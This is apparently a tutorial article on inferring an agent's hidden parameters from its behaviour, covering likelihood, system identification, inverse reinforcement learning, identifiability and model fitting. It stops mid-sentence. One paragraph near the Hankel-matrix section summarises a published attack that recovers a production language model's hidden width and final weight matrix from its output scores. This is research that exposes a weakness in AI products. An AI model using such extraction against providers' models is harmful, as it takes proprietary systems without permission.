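# Inferring an agent's internal parameters from its behaviour

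## What is observed, what is hidden, and how a model connects them

An observer sees only the behaviour of an agent (a person, animal or machine), such as how long it takes on a task, how often it makes mistakes and how it improves with practice. Inferring the agent's internal parameters means using this behaviour to estimate the hidden quantities that produced it, such as how fast the agent takes in information, how cautiously it responds or what goal it pursues. Psychologists, control engineers and computer scientists have each developed methods for this, largely independently.

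People's average speed and accuracy on a task may not show who is better at it. The Psychonomic Society's *How accurate does the tortoise have to be to beat the hare?* describes Amy and Rich, who look for an English pea among sugar snap peas. Amy takes 422 milliseconds on average and gets about 88% right, while Rich takes 467 milliseconds and gets 95% right. They could be equally good, with Amy taking more risks. Amy could be better but lose her advantage by hurrying, or Rich could be better. The averages fit all three explanations. A third participant, George, matches Rich's 95% but takes 517 milliseconds. He may be worse than Rich at finding peas, or he may see the pea just as soon and only be slower to press the key.

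A person's average performance at a single speed-accuracy setting mixes their strategy with the difficulty of the task. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, attributes this problem to the amount of evidence a person requires before choosing. By changing that amount, the same person can produce anything from very fast guessing to very slow, near-perfect performance.

One remedy is to combine speed and accuracy into a single score. Heinrich Liesefeld and Markus Janczyk, whose work the Psychonomic Society article reports, tested four such scores on simulated data, where they knew which participants were more able and which were only more cautious. All four scores responded to ability, but three also responded strongly to caution. The exception, the Balanced Integration Score, standardises accuracy and response time across the sample, then subtracts the standardised time from the standardised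 accuracy. It ranks Rich first, Amy second and George last. If a fourth participant joins who takes 900 milliseconds and gets 93% right, the spread of response times grows, speed counts for less, and George overtakes Amy, although neither of them has changed. The score can therefore rank people within a sample, but because it depends on who else is in the sample, it is a poor candidate for an internal parameter of Amy's. To infer such a parameter, an observer needs a model of how Amy produces her answers.

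### From parameters to behaviour and back

In such a model, Amy is the agent. The inputs are the pictures of peas, one per trial, and the behaviour is which key she presses and when. A processing parameter is a number in the model that governs how the agent turns inputs into behaviour, such as a delay, a noise level or a learning rate. The architecture is the fixed arrangement of stages, memories and procedures that these parameters belong to. The diffusion model, for example, is a standard model of quick two-way choices. Its architecture is a process that adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two thresholds, and its processing parameters include the speed of accumulation and the distance between the thresholds.

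Architecture and parameters together make a forward model, which gives the probability $P(y \mid x, \theta)$ of each possible behaviour $y$ given parameter values $\theta$ and inputs $x$. Running it forwards is easy, since one only has to pick values for $\theta$ and simulate an Amy. The observer knows $x$ and $y$ and must solve the inverse problem, which is to find the values of $\theta$ that make the observed behaviour probable.

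A coin shows what "make probable" means. Suppose all an agent does is toss a coin whose chance of heads, $p$, is unknown, and the observer sees seven heads and three tails in some particular order. The forward model gives that sequence the probability

$$p^7(1-p)^3.$$

For a fair coin this comes to about 0.00098, for $p = 0.7$ to about 0.0022, and for $p = 0.9$ it falls back to 0.00048. With the data held fixed and $p$ allowed to vary, the expression is called the likelihood of $p$. It peaks at 0.7, which is therefore the maximum likelihood estimate. The peak is shallow, though: a bias of 0.7 makes the tosses only 2.3 times as probable as a fair coin does. Seventy heads in a hundred tosses put the peak in the same place but raise that ratio to about 3,700, so the shape of the curve tells the observer how far to trust the estimate. (The likelihood is not the probability that $p$ equals 0.7.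 To get that, the observer must also bring a prior opinion about coins.)

The same principle applies to Amy, though the arithmetic is longer. The forward model assigns a probability to each of her responses. The observer multiplies these probabilities across all trials and looks for the $\theta$ that makes the product largest. Engineers who instead minimise the squared distance between prediction and measurement often get the same estimate, because the two methods agree when the measurement errors are independent and Gaussian.

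The parameters an observer can infer depend on what the record contains. Latencies, the times from input to response, depend on processing rate, caution and fixed delays such as the time a hand needs to move. In a game, thinking time may also depend on how far ahead a player looks. Error rates depend on noise and ability, but also on caution, so the two kinds of data are far more informative together than apart. Slowing down should help Amy if she errs because she hurries, but it will help much less if she errs because her eyesight is poor.

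Learning curves plot performance against practice and give evidence about rates of learning and forgetting. A flat curve is ambiguous, since the agent may have learned nothing or may have already known the task. The coarsest record is task success, a list of which tasks the agent completed and which it failed. It gives evidence about the agent's ability relative to the tasks' difficulty and, when tasks are long, about how often the agent makes a mistake it cannot recover from.

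### Black boxes and grey boxes

Inferring an agent's internal parameters from its behaviour is a case of what control engineers call system identification. This means building a model of a dynamical system, one whose future depends on its past, from measured inputs and outputs. Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification* describes the core of it as choosing a class of models, selecting the one that fits the data well without being too complex, and checking that model against fresh data.

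The classes differ in how much the modeller claims to know beforehand. A black-box model is a flexible mathematical function whose coefficients don't represent anything in particular. A white-box model is derived entirely from first principles. A grey-box model falls between the two, taking its structure from knowledge of the system and its parameter values from data. Ljung gives the example of an immersion heater. A linear model from the heater's voltage to the water's temperature will fail, because power drives the temperature and is proportional to the square of the voltage. The same linear model may work if its input is the squared voltage.

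Cognitive models are grey boxes, meaning that their structure comes from theory and their parameters are estimated from data. In theory, evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and then a hand moves. The rate of accumulation, the threshold and the delay are estimated from data. The theory is much less secure than the physics used to model a heater.

The main reason to accept an insecure theory is that it makes a model's parameters interpretable. A black box might predict Amy's next response just as well, but nobody can read a delay or a level of caution off its coefficients, because a parameter represents such a quantity only when the model's structure gives it that role. Grey boxes also make better use of scarce data, because they usually have fewer parameters to fit. By one approximation that Ljung reports, a model with $d$ parameters fitted to $N$ observations has an average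 squared error on new data about $(1 + d/N)/(1 - d/N)$ times its error on the data it was fitted to. With a hundred observations, the error on new data is about 15% higher than the error on the fitted data for seven parameters, and three times as high for fifty.

Grey-box models can be hard to fit. Ljung reports that in simulation tests on small linear systems with six physical parameters, a search from random starting values reached the best solution in between 0% and 18% of attempts. Engineers mostly want a model for prediction or control, and Ljung advises them to seek reasonable approximations rather than the truth. That advice is sound for a heater controller but less suitable for someone who wants to know how cautious Amy is, because a model can predict her behaviour well even if its internal workings are wrong.

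### Goals as hidden quantities

Some hidden quantities concern what the agent is trying to bring about. To infer these, researchers need a formal description of a situation in which goals make a difference, and the usual one is the Markov decision process. As Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, set it out, it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each state after taking a given action in a given state, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward function $R$ that assigns a number to each state or to each pair of state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It gives an action for every state, or a probability for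 every action in every state. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

A rat is at a fork in a maze. One arm leads in one step to a food pellet worth 6 to the rat, the other in three steps to a pellet worth 10, and the run ends when it eats. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the near pellet has a discounted value of 5.4 and the far one 7.29, so the optimal policy is to take the far pellet. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the values are 3 and 1.25, so the optimal policy is to take the near one. An observer who sees the rat take the near pellet might call it impatient, but a patient rat with $\gamma = 0.9$ would do the same if it valued the far pellet at only 7. More than one reward function can usually explain the same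 behaviour.

Reinforcement learning computes a good policy from rewards. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring the reward function from the agent's policy or observed behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) applies likelihood directly to this problem by computing, for each candidate reward function, how probable the observed actions would be if the agent were pursuing it.

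If the observer assumes a perfectly optimal agent, one odd action gives an otherwise good candidate a likelihood of zero. Many methods therefore assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the product of its value and a number called the inverse temperature. With an inverse temperature of 1, the rat that values the arms at 5.4 and 7.29 goes far 87% of the time, but at 0.1 it does so only 55% of the time. The inverse temperature is also hidden, so the observer has to account for it too.

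### Where the methods came from

The psychological tradition grew out of work on nerves. In the mid-1800s, as Heitz recounts, Hermann von Helmholtz measured how fast a frog's nerve conducts signals. He stimulated the nerve at two points, one nearer the muscle than the other, and divided the distance between them by the difference in how long the muscle took to contract. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders applied the same logic to thought. According to Radboud University's *Biography F.C. Donders*, he and his student De Jaager began their reaction-time experiments in the early 1860s, when most scientists still thought mental operations were instantaneous. Donders compared a simple task with one that he supposed added a single mental step, and took the extra time as the duration of that step.

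An early report in *Physiology and Pathology of the Brain and Nervous System* gives some of his figures. Having to signal with the right hand for a red light and the left for a white one added 0.154 seconds. Naming one of two letters shown to the participant added 0.166 seconds on average, while repeating one of two vowels spoken aloud added only 0.056. Both of these vocal tasks involved a choice between two sounds, yet one added about three times as much time as the other, so the subtraction can hardly have measured a fixed time for choosing. The method works only if one task in each subtraction adds exactly one process to the other, and reaction times alone do not show whether it does.

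The idea has lasted all the same. Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*, call it a central tenet of cognitive neuroscience, and researchers still divide reaction times into steps. *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram* used brain recordings from 26 people to divide the reaction time in one task into five steps, one of which was the decision itself. Within behavioural work, the larger change came in 1960, when the statistician Mervyn Stone published a random-walk model of choice. Heitz credits the model with specific predictions about the shapes of reaction-time distributions and how they change as people trade speed for accuracy. Those predictions made it a full forward model, whereas Donders had worked with the difference between two average reaction times.

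Ljung credits Lotfi Zadeh with coining the control engineering term "system identification" in 1956, though *Four Encounters with System Identification* traces the basic techniques back to Gauss. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later posed the problem for goals, which is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour, its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of its environment if available. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms and characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, under which no action is better than any other.

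### What every such inference assumes

Methods from every tradition rely on the same four assumptions: the model has the right form, the parameters stay constant while the observer collects data, the observer knows the inputs, and different parameter values lead to different behaviour.

Boag et al. (2025) say in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling* that valid inference depends on a close match between the model's assumptions and the task. Even a small mismatch can badly distort the inference. Ljung describes a system whose output is $u + 0.01u^3$, where $u$ is the present input. The system has no memory, and the cubic term looks negligible. Yet for a certain input signal, the best-fitting linear model is dynamic and responds very strongly to slow changes. An observer who trusted that model would wrongly conclude that the system has memory.

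An agent's parameters may not stay constant if it can change its approach. People often slow down after an error, and they can choose to favour speed or accuracy. If Amy rushes through the first half of a session and takes care in the second, a single fitted value for her caution may describe neither half.

The relevant inputs are those that reach the agent, which may differ from what the experimenter laid out. A rat that takes the near pellet may not have known about the far one, in which case we can infer very little about its patience or tastes from its choice.

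The requirement that behaviour vary with the parameter can fail even when every other requirement is met. If the peas are so easy to spot that everyone scores 100%, accuracy doesn't show who sees them better. The requirement can also fail if the observer of the coin hears the results from someone who may misreport them. A coin with a 0.7 chance of heads and an honest reporter yields 70% reported heads, but so does a coin with a 0.9 chance and a reporter who swaps heads and tails a quarter of the time, since $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.7$. The two pairs of values are observationally equivalent, so no number of further tosses would distinguish them.

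## What behaviour can determine, checked before collecting data

One formula covers the coin and its unreliable reporter. If the coin lands heads with probability $p$ and the reporter swaps heads and tails with probability $e$, the observer hears "heads" with probability

$$r = p(1-e) + (1-p)e.$$

Two parameter settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are observationally equivalent if $P(y \mid x, \theta) = P(y \mid x, \theta')$ for every behaviour $y$ and every input $x$ considered. For example, all pairs of values with the same $r$ are observationally equivalent. The observer can check whether two settings are equivalent from the forward model alone, before collecting data.

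Whether the reports determine both $p$ and $e$ depends on which inputs the observer considers. If the observer gives the reporter a coin with two heads, any report of tails must be a swap, and the share of such reports gives $e$. Once $e$ is known, the reports of ordinary tosses give $p$, unless $e$ is one half, when the reports carry no information about the coin.

A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited noise-free data would fix it uniquely. With an honest reporter, $p$ is structurally identifiable because every value of $p$ gives a different $r$. A parameter is practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data at hand fix it closely enough to be useful. Ten tosses are too few for most purposes, since seven heads in ten is only weak evidence against a fair coin.

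A parameter is partially identifiable when the data narrow its range but don't determine its value. Suppose the observer knows that $r$ is 0.7 and assumes that the reporter is right more often than wrong. Then $p = (0.7 - e)/(1 - 2e)$, which rises from 0.7 when $e$ is 0 to 1 when $e$ is 0.3, so the observer knows only that $p$ lies between 0.7 and 1. In other models, the data determine a combination of parameters exactly but not the individual values.

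### A dog with three parameters

Take a guard dog with a single internal quantity, its level of alarm $x$. At each moment the dog keeps a fraction $a$ of its alarm and adds $b$ times the loudness $u$ of any noise it hears. It barks with loudness $y$, which is $c$ times its alarm:

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + b\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = c\,x(t).$$

Suppose the dog starts calm, hears one noise of loudness 1 at time 0, and then hears nothing more. Its barks have loudness $bc$, $abc$, $a^2bc$ and so on. The first bark gives the product $bc$, and dividing the second by the first gives $a$. No experiment with noises can determine $b$ and $c$ separately, because the model is linear. The response to any given series of noises is a sum of scaled and delayed copies of the response to a single noise, so it depends only on $a$ and $bc$. A sensitive dog that barks softly ($b = 6$, $c = 1$) and a less sensitive one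 that barks loudly ($b = 2$, $c = 3$) will therefore bark identically in response to the same noises if they have the same $a$.

Multiplying $b$ by any number $k$ and dividing $c$ by $k$ only changes the units in which alarm is measured. To separate $b$ from $c$, the observer would need an independent way to fix those units, such as a heart-rate monitor that shows how alarmed the dog is when it barks. If $bc$ is zero, the observer cannot determine even $a$, because a dog that never barks gives no sign of how quickly it calms down.

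Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that inputs and outputs determine only the part of a linear system that is both controllable and observable, however many internal variables the system has. Controllable means that inputs can drive that part into any state, and observable means that outputs eventually reveal its state. If noises also relieve the dog's boredom, but boredom has no effect on its barking, then boredom is unobservable and the observer has no grounds for including it in a model of the dog or leaving it out.

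A minimal realisation is a description with the fewest internal variables that still reproduces the responses. Kalman showed that if the system's parameters stay constant, any two minimal realisations differ only by an invertible change of coordinates, which is the many-variable version of changing the units of alarm. *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory* (De Schutter, 2000) gives formulas from which we can count how much behaviour leaves undetermined. With one input, one output and $n$ internal variables, a general description has $n(n+2)$ coefficients (leaving aside any immediate effect of the input on the output), while a standard form needs at most $2n$. The dog has three coefficients, of which behaviour fixes two combinations. An agent with five internal variables has 35, of which behaviour fixes ten combinations.

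It matters here that the parameters are constant. Kalman points out that when they vary over time, the same responses can have one realisation that settles down and another that is unstable, so an observer may be unable to tell even whether the system is internally stable. Linearity matters less for this result, which *Existence and uniqueness of minimal realizations of nonlinear systems* extends to a broad class of systems with smooth nonlinear equations.

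In his 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, Edward Moore studied what experiments can determine about the internal states of a finite machine. Such a machine has a finite number of states, each with a fixed output, and its current state and input determine its next state. A rat that alternates between left and right turns could have two states, or four that it passes through in a cycle, and no experiment on its turns could distinguish the two. Merging all the states that no sequence of inputs can distinguish gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour. Moore showed that this machine is unique except for the names of its states, provided the machine can get from any state to any other.

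He also proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some different machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart. For example, after nine hundred runs, a rat that alternates between left and right for a thousand runs and then always turns left has behaved exactly like a rat that will always alternate. An observer can rule out such machines only by assuming a limit on the number of states.

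### Serial or parallel

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty over whether people process several items one at a time (serially) or all at once (in parallel). In *A note on the identifiably of parallel and serial processes*, the mathematical psychologist James Townsend summarised what an observer can and cannot identify when processing times are exponential, meaning that a process has the same chance of finishing in the next moment however long it has been running.

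Suppose Amy checks two pictures for a pea at the same time, and each check takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 200 milliseconds. While both checks are running, one of them is twice as likely to finish at any moment as a single check would be, so the first finishes after 100 milliseconds on average. The other is then no nearer to finishing than when it began, so it takes another 200 milliseconds on average. Now suppose Amy checks the pictures one after the other, in random order, and the times are still exponential, but with a mean of 100 milliseconds for the first check and 200 for the second. Her finishing times have exactly the same distribution as before.

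This serial Amy is odd because her first check is always the fast one. A more natural serial Amy would average 200 milliseconds on each check, but a parallel process can produce the same times as hers too. If two parallel checks share a fixed capacity, each runs at half speed, with a mean of 400 milliseconds, until one finishes. The first finishes after 200 milliseconds on average, and the other then uses all the capacity and takes another 200 on average.

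Because parallel models can mimic serial ones, a well-known inference about memory was undermined. In 1966 Saul Sternberg found that the time people take to search their short-term memory rises in a straight line with the number of items in it, and he concluded that they search serially. His result counted against a parallel search at full capacity, whose times rise along a flattening curve. If the time to check each item is exponentially distributed with a mean of 200 milliseconds, such a search takes 200, 300, 367 and 417 milliseconds on average for one to four items. But a parallel search that shares a fixed capacity takes 200, 400, 600 and 800 milliseconds, exactly as a serial search does. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, complained that researchers were still treating straight lines as a sign of serial processing, although he and others had proved by 1977 that wide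 classes of serial and parallel models are equivalent. A rising line shows only that capacity is limited, though a flat line can, under certain conditions, be strong evidence for parallel processing.

Changing the inputs can break the equivalence. The experimenter blurs one picture, then the other, then both, and compares the mean times. The table shows what happens if blurring a picture raises the mean time to check that picture from 200 to 400 milliseconds.

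| Architecture | Neither blurred | One blurred | Both blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, both checks needed | 400 | 600 | 800 |
| Parallel, both checks needed | 300 | 467 | 600 |
| Parallel, first to finish is enough | 100 | 133 | 200 |

In the serial case, each blur adds 200 milliseconds whether or not the other picture is blurred. In the parallel case where Amy needs both checks, the second blur adds less than the first (133 milliseconds against 167) because some of the extra time overlaps. If she needs only one finished check, the second blur adds more (67 milliseconds against 33). Townsend reports proofs of these patterns for broad classes of models, so the patterns don't depend on the exponential times used here.

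The odd serial Amy could imitate the parallel one when neither picture was blurred. When the experimenter blurs the left picture, she can keep this up only if the average of her first check rises from 100 to 133 milliseconds, even on trials where she starts with the right picture. The test rules this out by assuming selective influence, which means that each manipulation affects only the process it is aimed at. That assumption can fail, for instance if a blurred picture distracts Amy from its neighbour. *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* (Townsend, Yang and Burns, 2011) lists three other properties that researchers have often confused with architecture: when processing stops, whether the processes depend on one another, and how much capacity there is.

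### Changing the representation and the process together

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as abstract descriptions called propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle this, because any difference in representation can be offset by a difference in the processes that work on it.

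He divides a theory of the mind into three processes. $E$ encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, $T$ turns one representation into another, and $D$ turns a representation into a response. Suppose a one-to-one map $f$ translates every representation in this theory into one of a different kind, and a computable inverse $f^{-1}$ translates it back. A rival theory can then use the new representations with the processes $E' = fE$, $T' = fTf^{-1}$ and $D' = Df^{-1}$. Reading from right to left, each translation cancels:

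$$D'T'E' = Df^{-1}\,fTf^{-1}\,fE = DTE.$$

The two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. The algebra is the same as for the dog, where $b$ encodes the noise, $a$ transforms the alarm and $c$ turns the result into barking.

Anderson's example is an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In a pictorial theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares, turns it in small steps until it is upright, and compares it with a stored letter. In a propositional theory, the mind holds a list of the letter's lines, their lengths and their angles to an axis, and rotates the letter by changing its recorded orientation in small steps. In both theories, a greater tilt takes more steps, so both predict that response time increases with tilt.

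For response times to match exactly, we need an extra assumption. If the rival mind actually translates back, applies $T$ and translates forward again at every step, it must do all three in the time the original mind needs for $T$ alone. Anderson allows this because too little was known about the brain to rule it out, and adds that a simpler version of $T'$ usually exists anyway. He accepts that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice, and that physiological data might be used to settle it.

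Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He objected, among other things, to the assumption that an invertible map connects the states of rival theories. Such a map can't exist if one representation drops details that the other keeps. Someone who remembers a picture of a tiger might be able to count its stripes, while someone who remembers only "a striped tiger" can't, so asking how many stripes it had could reveal the difference. Anderson's theorem does require an invertible map, so the dispute is over how often real theories meet that condition.

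Another reply to Anderson's proof concerns timing. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, evidence for choosing between programs with the same input-output behaviour has to come indirectly, from their intermediate states. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn held that the main evidence of this kind is relative complexity, or how much more work one task takes than another. Anderson's rival theory can always match the original theory's timing if each theory is free to set its own duration for each basic operation. But the rival may well fail to match it on some tasks if a theory has to use the same operations, with the same durations, across many tasks. The proof is correct, but researchers can still test a representation together with a restricted set of processes, which is what most actual theories of cognition propose.

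### Choosing inputs and calculating what they reveal

Even a structurally identifiable parameter can't be determined from behaviour if the inputs don't vary in the right way. Suppose the dog's neighbours run a machine that makes a constant noise of loudness 1, and the observer arrives long after it started, when the barking has settled at $bc/(1-a)$. A dog with $bc = 1$ and $a = 0.5$ barks at loudness 2, and so does a dog with $bc = 0.4$ and $a = 0.8$. After a single noise followed by silence, the first dog barks at 1, 0.5, 0.25 and the second at 0.4, 0.32, 0.256, so the observer can tell them apart immediately. Engineers call this useful variation in the inputs excitation. Models of practice and forgetting also need it, since a single test score can reflect either.

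For models with many parameters, the Fisher information matrix does the same job by calculation. It measures how sharply the likelihood falls, on average, as the parameters move away from their true values. If the measurement noise is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model predicts the outputs $\mu_1(\theta), \mu_2(\theta), \dots$, the matrix is

$$I(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \nabla\mu_i(\theta)\,\nabla\mu_i(\theta)^{\top},$$

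where $\nabla\mu_i$ lists how fast the $i$-th prediction changes with each parameter. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent directions in which a small change in the parameters alters the predictions. For three barks after a single noise, raising $b$ slightly changes the predictions in proportion to 1, $a$ and $a^2$, and raising $c$ changes them in the same proportions. The matrix therefore has rank 2, although the model has three parameters. Raising $b$ by one per cent and lowering $c$ by one per cent makes practically no difference.

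If the observer treats $bc$ as a single parameter, the matrix has full rank, and its inverse gives the best achievable precision. With $a = 0.5$, $bc = 1$ and random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, three barks give a standard error of about 0.08 for $a$ at best. For a quieter dog with $bc = 0.1$, the standard error is 0.8, which is useless for a fraction between 0 and 1. The parameter $a$ is structurally identifiable in both dogs, but estimating it equally precisely in the quiet dog requires a noise ten times as loud or a hundred repetitions.

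The calculation requires a guess at the parameter values, so it helps to repeat it for several plausible ones. It also tests only small changes in those values. For example, if the observer records every second bark after a single noise, the data contain $bc$, $a^2bc$ and $a^4bc$. The matrix has full rank, yet $a = 0.5$ and $a = -0.5$ fit equally well. The observer can rule out a negative value for a dog, but the rank test does not detect the ambiguity.

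Profile likelihoods can reveal problems of this kind. To draw one, the observer fixes one parameter at a value, finds the best fit for all the others, records the likelihood, and repeats this across the parameter's range. Observers commonly keep every value whose likelihood is at least about 15% of the maximum, which gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

For 70 heads in 100 tosses and an honest reporter, this interval for $p$ runs from 0.61 to 0.78. If the reporter may be wrong up to half the time, the profile climbs until $p$ reaches 0.7 and stays level from there to 1, because for every $p$ in that range some value of $e$ makes $r$ exactly 0.7. The interval then runs from 0.61 to 1. More tosses would steepen the climb but would not change the level stretch, so the profile shows both a practical problem (the climb) and a structural one (the level stretch). The observer can draw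 the same curve from simulated data before an experiment.

### When the number of internal variables shows

Although behaviour can't fix the coordinates of a linear system, it can show how many internal variables the minimal realisation needs. The method uses a Hankel matrix, which holds the response to a single pulse of input in its first row and the same series, shifted along by one place, in each row below:

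$$H = \begin{pmatrix} y(1) & y(2) & y(3) \\ y(2) & y(3) & y(4) \\ y(3) & y(4) & y(5) \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the dog with $a = 0.5$, every row is half the row above, so the matrix has rank 1. A second dog has two separate levels of alarm, one of which halves at each moment while the other keeps 80% of its value. If each contributes 1 to the first bark, the barks are 2, 1.3, 0.89, 0.637 and 0.472. The third row is 1.3 times the second minus 0.4 times the first, and the rank is 2. De Schutter describes the general theorem that the rank of a large enough Hankel matrix equals the number of variables in the minimal realisation.

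Noise makes this a matter of judgement, because a noisy matrix nearly always has full rank. One remedy, which De Schutter credits to Kung, is to look at the matrix's singular values and decide how many are large enough to count. Each singular value measures how much one independent pattern contributes to the matrix. For the dog with two alarms, they are 3.28, 0.08 and 0. An error of 0.05 in each bark would produce spurious singular values about as large as the second, so the observer would probably conclude that the dog had only one alarm.

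Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to language models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Such a model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word) a score for how well it would continue the text. Its last step computes these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of internal numbers, whose length $h$ is the model's hidden width, by a fixed matrix $W$. If $h$ were 2, every list of scores would be a weighted sum of the same two lists. In general, the rank of a table of many lists of scores equals $h$, provided that $W$ has full rank and the excitation condition holds, which here means that the texts vary enough for the internal numbers to span all $h$ dimensions.

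The method estimated the width to within one for five of the six open models whose width was known. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave a width of 757, while the designed width is 768. Carlini and colleagues found that the model uses only 757 dimensions, so the method had recovered the width that affects behaviour, much as Kalman's theorem suggests. They could recover $W$ only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix. They also measured the widths of some commercial models, after which OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make this harder.

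### What to do with a parameter that fails

The simplest remedy is to fix the parameter at some value. The dog model predicts just as well with $c = 1$, but $b$ then measures sensitivity in units of barking, so a dog with twice the $b$ of another may be more sensitive or merely louder. Users of the diffusion model similarly fix its noise level by convention, because multiplying the noise, the speed of accumulation and the distance between thresholds by the same number leaves every response unchanged.

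An observer can also take a parameter's value from elsewhere. Certara's *What is identifiability* discusses a drug that the body partly converts into another substance. In the model, the fraction converted can't be separated from the volume through which the new substance spreads. The article suggests taking the fraction from an earlier study, or assuming that the drug and the new substance spread through equal volumes. Any error in a borrowed value affects the estimate of the other parameter. If an observer takes $c$ from another dog and it is 20% too high, the estimate of $b$ will be about 17% too low.

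When nobody needs the separate values, combining parameters is more honest. The product $bc$ determines how loudly the dog barks at a given noise, which is all a neighbour would want to know. Someone who needs the separate values has to change the inputs or measure something else. Blurring a picture was enough to tell the serial and parallel models apart. No noise would separate $b$ from $c$, so the observer needed the heart-rate monitor. Similarly, a policy alone doesn't determine an agent's goals when its planner is also unknown.

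If none of this is possible, the observer can report the whole set of values that fit the data. For the coin and the unreliable reporter, that set runs from 0.61 to 1. It is wide, but it excludes a fair coin, which is enough for an observer who only wants to know whether the coin favours heads.

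## Fitting the model and trying it first on simulated agents

Even when the planned data could determine a parameter, the procedure for estimating it may fail. The search for the best fit may settle on the wrong values, the session may be too short, or the code may contain a mistake. These faults are much easier to notice with simulated agents, whose parameters the observer has chosen, than in real data, where nobody knows the true values.

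Following *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019), the observer first writes the forward model, simulates agents across the plausible range of parameter values, and fits the model to their behaviour. The observer then compares the estimates with the values used in the simulations, a check called parameter recovery, and fits real data only if the check succeeds. If the real estimates fall outside the simulated range, the observer runs new simulations that cover them.

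Their main example is a learner who chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines. One pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%, which the learner has to find out. In one of their models, the learner keeps a value $Q$ for each machine, starting at 0, and updates the value of the machine just played:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q).$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the machine paid out and 0 if it didn't, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, two payouts in a row raise a value from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.19. The learner is Boltzmann-rational, so it chooses the first machine with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\beta(Q_1 - Q_2)})$, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature.

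The likelihood is again a product over trials, but the probability of each choice now depends on the choices and payouts before it. A product of a few thousand such probabilities can be so small that a computer rounds it to zero, so the observer adds their logarithms instead. The same parameter values maximize both the sum and the product.

Simulating before fitting also shows how the parameters affect behaviour. For example, when $\beta$ is high, a high learning rate makes late choices worse, because the learner's values follow the latest payouts so closely that a little bad luck on the better machine makes it switch to the other one. Wilson and Collins also advise looking at the real data before fitting any model. In their experience, if simple measures show no sign of a process, fitting a model is unlikely to reveal it either.

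### Maximum likelihood and shrinkage

To find the maximum likelihood estimate, a computer usually starts from a guess and adjusts the parameters until no small change improves the fit. This takes little computation, but the search may stop at a local maximum that isn't the best fit overall. Researchers usually deal with this by running the search from many random starting points and keeping the best result, adding starting points until that result stops improving. Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, used 35 starts for each participant and each model.

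Maximum likelihood also gives extreme estimates when data are scarce. If a learner in a short session chooses the machine with the higher current value every time, the likelihood keeps rising with $\beta$, and its maximum likelihood estimate is infinite.

Hierarchical Bayesian fitting avoids this by estimating everyone at once. It assumes that the individuals' parameters come from a common distribution, learns that distribution from the whole group, and uses it as a prior for each person. Suppose that learning rates in a group are normally distributed with mean 0.3 and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$, and that one person's own data point to 0.6 with a standard error of $s = 0.1$. The combined estimate is

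$$\hat\alpha = w \times 0.6 + (1 - w) \times 0.3, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}.$$

The weight $w$ is one half, so the estimate is 0.45. This pull towards the group is called shrinkage. With four times as many trials, the standard error would halve, $w$ would rise to 0.8, and the estimate would be 0.54.

In this example shrinkage halves the average squared error across the group, but it pulls unusual people's estimates toward the group mean, so someone whose true learning rate is 0.6 will probably get too low an estimate. If patients and healthy volunteers share one group distribution, shrinkage can also reduce a real difference between them, so an observer who wants to compare them should give each group its own mean. Fitting also takes more computation, since it usually involves drawing thousands of samples from the joint distribution of everyone's parameters. And because each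 person's estimate depends partly on other people's data, a later analysis that treats the estimates as independent measurements may mislead.

### Fitting by simulation

Both methods need a likelihood, which can be hard to calculate when part of what happens inside the agent is random. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, asked 59 people to judge which of two striped patches had the higher contrast. Their model agent perceives the true contrast difference $c$ plus a constant bias $\eta$ and random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. It decides on "right" if the total is positive, and then presses the wrong key with probability $\tau$. The observer knows $c$ but not what the agent perceived, and so has to average over everything it might have perceived. For this task the average has a formula:
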